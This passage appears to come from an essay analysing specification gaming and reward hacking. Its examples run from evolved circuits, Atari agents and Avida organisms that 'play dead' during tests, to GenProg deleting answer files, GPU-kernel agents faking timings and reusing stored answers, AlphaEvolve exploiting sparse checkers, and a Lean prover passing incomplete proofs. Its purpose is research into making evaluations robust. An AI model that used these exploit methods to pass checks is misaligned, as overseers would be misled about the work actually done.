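Thompson's 250,000 tests took two to three weeks. The hexapod's designers ran 40 million simulated trials, 160 times as many, in about two weeks to produce a single map of gaits. If one candidate in a million triggers a quirk, there is a 22% chance that 250,000 independent tests will include such a candidate, and 40 million almost certainly will.

By that arithmetic, physical search probably seldom finds quirks that rare. But the couplings in the circuit experiments evidently weren't rare. Layzell found radio reception and a dependence on a soldering iron in 20 runs, and a dependence on an oscilloscope in earlier runs. An unconstrained transistor circuit interacts with its surroundings in so many ways that even a short search finds a useful one.

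Electronics is also the most favourable case for physical search. The maker of Thompson's chip had designed it so that no configuration could damage it, which meant that Thompson could test any configuration evolution produced. Researchers who work with legged robots or expensive reagents have to rule out many candidates in advance, including some that would have been surprising.

### Lambert's suggestion about side effects

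Nathan Lambert suggests in Interconnects that exploitation outside a simulator might combine a small gain in the reward with a dramatic effect on "a subsystem not directly captured in the reward". He reasons that a reward is a single number, so anything the designers leave out has a weight of zero. If one action earns 10.0 and another earns 10.1 but overheats a building, an agent that maximises the reward takes the second.

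Skalse and colleagues give an example of when leaving things out of a reward does harm. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot never ranks a worse choice above a better one. In this example, omissions are safe as long as the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single included room.

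Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising a reward that covers only some of what matters can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad. The proof assumes that each further improvement to a feature adds less value and takes more resources, so the agent keeps giving up more of what the reward omits for smaller and smaller gains.

Spiegelman's RNA fits Lambert's description fairly well. The ability to make viruses had a weight of zero, and the RNA lost it entirely in exchange for faster copying. The change was in the evolving molecule, though, not in its surroundings.

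The circuits fit Lambert's worry about damage to other systems less well, because their surroundings affected them rather than the other way around. Layzell's radio picked up signals from nearby computers, but there is no sign that it disturbed them, and the oscillators depended on the soldering iron without affecting it. The measure did not account for whether a circuit would still work in different surroundings, so the resulting designs were fragile.

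These experiments couldn't easily have produced the damage Lambert describes. Thompson's circuit had one output pin, connected to measuring equipment, and the light-seeking robots had two small motors and a pen. Lambert was mostly concerned with software, where an agent's actions can reach many other people and systems.

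## Search in games, programs and proof checkers

When software has no target system, any behaviour in it passes the transfer test automatically, even behaviour that exploits a bug. For such software, the deflationary reading must therefore rely on its second premise, that sound programs would contain no errors for a search to exploit.

A specification states precisely what a program should do. Here, a program is sound if it meets its specification for every input that a search could reach. Engineers often call a program robust if it copes with odd inputs and heavy use, but this is a weaker property, because a robust game can still have a fault that players don't trigger for decades.

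### Games with faults

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved neural networks to play eight Atari games. They wanted to know whether a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s could match a more specialised one from OpenAI, and weren't looking for bugs. In each generation, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network and let each copy play one game. It then averaged the 50 best, giving more weight to the better ones, to produce the next network.

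One of the three training runs on Q\*bert produced a network that finished the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. Because of a bug, the game didn't move on to the second level. The platforms blinked and the score kept rising until the time limit, to nearly a million points. The previous record for a learning program was around 24,000. Lehman and colleagues add that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

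Even this network triggered the bug only some of the time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested it in 30 games that differed only in their starting conditions, and 22 ended with low scores. The average over all 30 was 263,242, roughly consistent with eight games near a million points and 22 of a few thousand. The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points.

The bug was evidently rare, since the researchers did 24 long training runs across the eight games and report bugs only in Q\*bert. But a thousand generations amount to 798,000 games, and the runs could last thousands of generations. Few human players would keep making random-looking hops for that long.

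In another Q\*bert strategy, the agent waited at the edge of the pyramid until an enemy came close, then jumped off. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent points. The agent repeated this for the rest of the game. Lehman and colleagues say that a known bug kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and his co-authors say that the agent did lose a life but earned enough points for killing the enemy to gain a new one. If they are right, the game followed its rules, and the strategy used a measure loophole that fixing bugs would not remove.

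The agent did nothing so strange in most of the other games. In Seaquest, it dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon died because it ignored its oxygen supply. In Alien, it picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where new enemies appeared, which a keen human player might also do.

The tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents exploited faults in other people's programs. It came from a 1997 class competition played on an infinite board, where five in a row won. Its neural network used exponential functions to compute coordinates, so it could easily choose a square very far away. Such a move was legal, but the other programs crashed when they enlarged their stored boards to include it.

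If an opponent's program stored one byte for every square in a rectangle, a move a million squares away in each direction would need a trillion bytes of memory, far more than any student's computer had. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed a few extra bytes. The bug was in the opponents' software, but the win still counted because a program that crashed forfeited the match.

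For game testing, *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) proposes rewarding agents for new experiences instead of for winning. Such agents could also trigger crashes and sudden drops in frame rate as they explore.

*CCPT* (2022) compares several kinds of testing agent in a 3D game world where the researchers had planted bugs. Agents driven only by curiosity came across 10 bugs during training, but the system flagged only 3 of them for the designers. The paper's own method, which combines curiosity with imitation of human play, was clearly better at finding and flagging bugs. The gap between 10 and 3 suggests that collections of surprising cases miss many faults, because a search can run into a bug without anyone noticing.

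### Surprises without an error

Thomas Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened. According to Lehman and colleagues, complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Tierra's parasites depended on a feature that Ray had designed to make programs tolerate mutations. Code in Tierra jumps to a nearby stretch of code that matches a short pattern, rather than to a numbered address, and the matching code can belong to a neighbour.

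An organism could therefore lose its own copying routine and run a neighbour's instead. These parasites had less code to copy, so they reproduced using less processor time. Hosts escaped them when mutations changed the hosts' patterns. Other organisms evolved to capture the parasites' processor time, and some cooperated with close copies of themselves until cheats exploited them.

Every instruction in Tierra worked as Ray intended, so the parasites did not result from a simulator bug. He could have stopped them by barring organisms from running one another's code, but that would have changed the design.

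In an Avida experiment by Laura Grabowski and colleagues, organisms earned rewards for following a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. They could sense nutrients and turns but not the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end, though it would presumably have failed on a trail of a different length.

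Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how complex functions evolve. The hardest function in their experiment was deciding whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. It evolved in about half the populations, in a different way each time, using 17 to 43 instructions. The routes evolution took surprised the researchers most. Some successful lines of descent included harmful mutations, and in two cases such a mutation cut fitness by half.

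The Avida organisms that "played dead" in Charles Ofria's test also ran on software that worked correctly. His second version of the test, with random inputs, failed for a reason that a short calculation makes clear. Suppose an organism performs the tasks that speed up its copying with probability p. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and if it survives, it gets the extra speed a fraction p of the time. Its expected gain is proportional to

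p(1 − p),

which is highest when p is one half. If Ofria had repeated the test k times, the gain would have been proportional to p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest at p = 1/(k + 1). With nine tests, the best strategy is to perform the tasks 10% of the time, and the gain falls from 0.25 to about 0.04. More testing shrinks the reward for evasion but never removes it. Ofria's eventual solution worked because he measured copying speed in the organisms' normal environment, where slowing down had a real cost.

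Babak Hodjat suspected a bug when his system evolved a solution that looked too short to be correct. The task was a multiplexer, a circuit in which some inputs select which of the other inputs to pass on. Hodjat's team expected to find an error in the scoring, but the solution passed when they tested it on every possible case.

The explanation was the order in which the program evaluated its rules. If a program checks rules in a fixed order and applies the first one that matches, later rules needn't exclude cases that earlier rules have already handled. The evolved solution relied on this to use fewer rules. It was correct in that program but might fail in one that evaluated rules in a different order.

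Exhaustive testing is practical only for small problems. A multiplexer with three select inputs and eight data inputs has 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible cases. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to check them all. For most software, showing that no fault exists therefore requires a proof.

In the game Core War, players write short programs called warriors, which share one computer memory and try to crash each other. Code and data occupy the same memory, so warriors can overwrite their opponents or themselves. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve warriors in rounds, with each new warrior competing against all the earlier ones.

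As warriors from separate runs got better against a wide range of opponents, they also behaved more alike. If that pattern is common, someone who had seen one run could partly predict the next, even though the search had no fixed opponent to beat. The warriors may have converged because the game rewards a few general strategies, or because the language model's training data probably included descriptions of human-written warriors.

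A computer can implement the rules of Go exactly. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised professional players with the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, and the move was both legal and strong.

### Programs scored by tests

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. It scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes, which people write with human programmers in mind. Lehman and colleagues report that when MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a faulty sorting program, it changed the program to always return an empty list. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and an empty list counts as sorted.

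For a list a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, being in order means that

aᵢ ≤ aᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1.

An empty list has no neighbouring pairs, so none can be out of order. The check worked correctly, but it was incomplete. A second check that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have rejected the empty list.

In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, so the test function had nothing to compare against and gave every candidate a perfect score. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

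A program that can delete the files used to test it has access to more than its task requires. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents they were testing in 2026 also acted on real outside systems.

Recent cases come mostly from work on GPU kernels, small programs that do one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Language models write the kernels, and a test program checks their answers and measures their speed.

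*Kevin* (2025), which used test results to train a model, describes a fault in KernelBench, a popular set of kernel-writing tasks. The test program ran a reference version immediately before the candidate, and the candidate's output reused the memory that held the reference version's correct answers. A kernel that calculated only part of its output correctly could therefore pass, because the rest of the right answer was already in memory.

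*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that a later benchmark's checks rejected 589 submissions from AI agents as exploits, 14.5% of the total. The last row of the table assumes that each submission counts only once.

| Exploit | Submissions | How it raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | Calculated with less exact numbers, then converted the result back |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | Made the clock report shorter times |
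| Work in an unwatched queue | 100 | Ran the calculation where the timer didn't record it |
| Reused output | 67 | Saved correct answers during the accuracy check and returned them during the speed test |
| Other | 29 | Mostly further ways to evade the checks |

The lower-precision kernels, 44% of the exploits, did run faster. They passed because the accuracy check tolerated small errors, so they are measure loopholes, and some users might want them. Another 40% of the exploits produced false timings, either by replacing the clock or by doing work that it did not time. A properly protected test program would stop both methods.

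Most of these exploits probably didn't surprise the people who ran the benchmark, since they had written checks to catch them. The exploits are common, but most are already familiar, like the contact errors that robotics researchers write penalties for in advance.

Stricter tests leave much less to exploit. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests with four kinds of input to KernelBench. It also compared candidates with a reference version that already used a faster, less precise number format, so a kernel couldn't win just by switching to that format. Among the best kernels from five language models, 453 passed the hidden tests and beat the reference version. Two other language models examined the code of all 453, and the researchers confirmed six exploits, or 1.3%.

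That figure isn't directly comparable with the 14.5%, because the tasks and models differ and it covers only kernels that had passed the tougher tests. It could also be too low if both judges missed the same trick.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests each kernel in conditions closer to its actual use, by putting it into the software that runs a complete language model and measuring how quickly and accurately the model answers. Work in a hidden queue now counts toward the measured time, because the user has to wait for it. Stale answers quickly corrupt the model's output. The clock and the accuracy check run as separate processes that the kernel can't alter.

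The paper lists three types of exploit and argues that this design deals with all of them. The design resembles Ofria's solution in Avida, since both replace an artificial test with a measurement of what the designers care about. A lower-precision kernel could still do well, but only if the model's answers stayed accurate, and then it would be hard to call the kernel a cheat. The protection depends on the operating system keeping the processes apart, so the operating system has to be sound too.

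### Numerical checks in mathematics

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used evolutionary search on 67 mathematical problems. Their system, AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to alter computer programs, runs the altered programs, and keeps those that score well. The programs usually search for a mathematical object, such as an efficient arrangement of points, and a checker the researchers wrote scores the best object each program finds.

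The researchers observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding real solutions. Some checkers tested a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, at only a limited number of points. The system also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models that took part in the task.

A small example shows how the first kind of cheating works. Suppose a checker tests whether a function is positive at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Consider

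f(x) = (x − 0.505)² − 0.00002.

The function equals 0.000005 at the nearest test points, 0.50 and 0.51, so it passes, but it equals −0.00002 halfway between them. If the score improves as the function gets lower, search will tend to push the function below zero between test points.

The function above would pass even if the checker used exact fractions instead of the usual rounded numbers, because its values at the test points really are positive. Exact fractions do prevent a search from exploiting rounding errors, for example by overlapping two circles by an amount too small for the checker to register.

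To close the gap, the checker needs a bound on how sharply the function can bend. If its second derivative never exceeds M in size and the test points are a distance d apart, the function can't fall more than

Md²/8

below the lower of its values at two neighbouring test points. Here M is 2 and d is 0.01, so the largest possible drop is 0.000025. A checker that required at least 0.000025 at every test point would guarantee that the function was never negative, and it would reject f. Without that margin, using twice as many points would cut the possible dip to a quarter but leave something to exploit.

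AlphaEvolve also found real improvements. One problem concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a full line in every possible direction, within a finite grid of p × p × p points where p is prime and arithmetic wraps around. The aim is to use as few points as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found sets of at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. When p is 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The two largest terms match the best earlier result, so the gain is small.

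The researchers scored each construction on many large primes at once, which made it hard to score well with a trick that suited only one prime. Another AI system then wrote a proof of the formula, and a third converted the proof into a form that a computer could check completely. For four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult to convert, so the researchers checked it by hand.

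Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve did best on results within reach of current mathematics, where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. A correct result of this kind may be new without being very surprising.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A person or an AI states a theorem and writes a proof from commands called tactics. Lean expands these into a complete logical argument, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the argument, the formal statement follows from the assumptions the proof uses, unless the kernel has a bug.

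DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a family of AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. Some of the accepted proofs turned out to be incomplete. Independent accounts attribute this to `apply?`, a tactic that people use while writing a proof to search Lean's library for useful results. It leaves a gap if it remains in the finished proof. *LeanTree* (2025) names two proofs that relied on it, both of problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students.

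Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, trace the error to versions of Lean before 4.20.0. Lean normally warns the user when a proof has a gap. Under certain conditions, `apply?` suppressed the warning, and Lean reported success although the theorem had never passed the kernel's normal check. They count at least three affected proofs, including one from a collection of school-level competition problems. The fault was in the software around the kernel, and the kernel itself did not accept a false argument.

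It is less certain that training taught the model to exploit the fault. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model was first credited with solving 13 Putnam problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had missed. *LeanTree* suggests that the smaller model might have learned to use `apply?` while the larger one did not. This is plausible because training rewards whatever the checker accepts, but the model also wrote many attempts at each problem, and a habit of trying `apply?` when other tactics failed could have produced a few false successes without special training. *Prover Agent* (2025) reports that DeepSeek corrected its results in the second version of its paper.

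The bug has been fixed, but some researchers still use older versions of Lean that contain it. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model wrote what looked like a standard proof by induction. The main step tried several tactics and fell back on `apply?` when they failed. The proof compiled under Lean 4.9.0, and a scan for the word that normally marks a gap found nothing. The researchers then used Lean to list every assumption behind the theorem, and the list included the one that stands for a missing proof.

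Other shortcuts weaken the guarantee in similar ways. The tactic `native_decide` lets Lean trust the result of a compiled program, so the compiler has to be correct as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that known compiler bugs have made it possible to prove a contradiction. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a prover that found such a bug could "prove" anything.

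Even a perfect kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not be the problem its author intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which included a formal demonstration of an error, such as a counterexample. These counts can't be used as error rates, because many problems appear in several variants and some warnings are false alarms.

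Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Division by zero gives zero, and so does 2 − 3 when the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative. A formula that looks right on paper may therefore mean something else in Lean.

Other errors give a theorem a condition that can never hold, which makes the theorem true whatever it concludes. One problem required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain sequence. Lean could easily prove that this condition never held, presumably because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period.

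A faulty statement can also make a correct prover look worse. One problem concerned whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, it gave the general solution as

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ.

For n = 1, this means x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5. The left side of the original equation is then 28 and the right side is 40, because someone had swapped x and u. In the correct version, x = 1 and y = 4, so both sides equal 16. No sound checker should accept a proof of the false version, so even the best prover would fail this problem.

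### Which surprises depend on software faults

The cases differ in whether anyone could have prevented them by making the software meet its written specification.

| Surprise | Would sound software prevent it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Endless points in Q\*bert | Yes | The game failed to start the next level |
| Crashing tic-tac-toe opponents | Yes | Their programs couldn't handle a legal move |
| False timings for GPU kernels | Yes | Candidates could interfere with the clock |
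| Incomplete Lean proofs | Yes | Lean reported success without a full check |
| Empty lists from a sorting program | No | The test asked only for correct order |
| Proofs of badly stated theorems | No | The checker received the wrong statement |
| Parasites in Tierra | No | The rules allowed organisms to run other organisms' code |
| The short multiplexer solution | No | It was correct in every case |

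Defenders of the deflationary reading might say that the tests in the fifth and sixth rows aren't sound, because the designers wanted a sorted copy of the input and a proof of the original problem, and the tests accept other things. But this makes soundness depend on everything the designers wanted, including what they never wrote down, much as the failure-of-abstraction reply broadens the meaning of "bug". Sound software would then contain no loopholes by definition, and nobody could confirm that a program was sound, because a proof of soundness needs a written specification.

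Engineers can sometimes prove soundness if it means meeting the written specification, but the proof doesn't remove loopholes in the specification. The parasites and the short multiplexer solution would still have surprised their designers under either definition of soundness.
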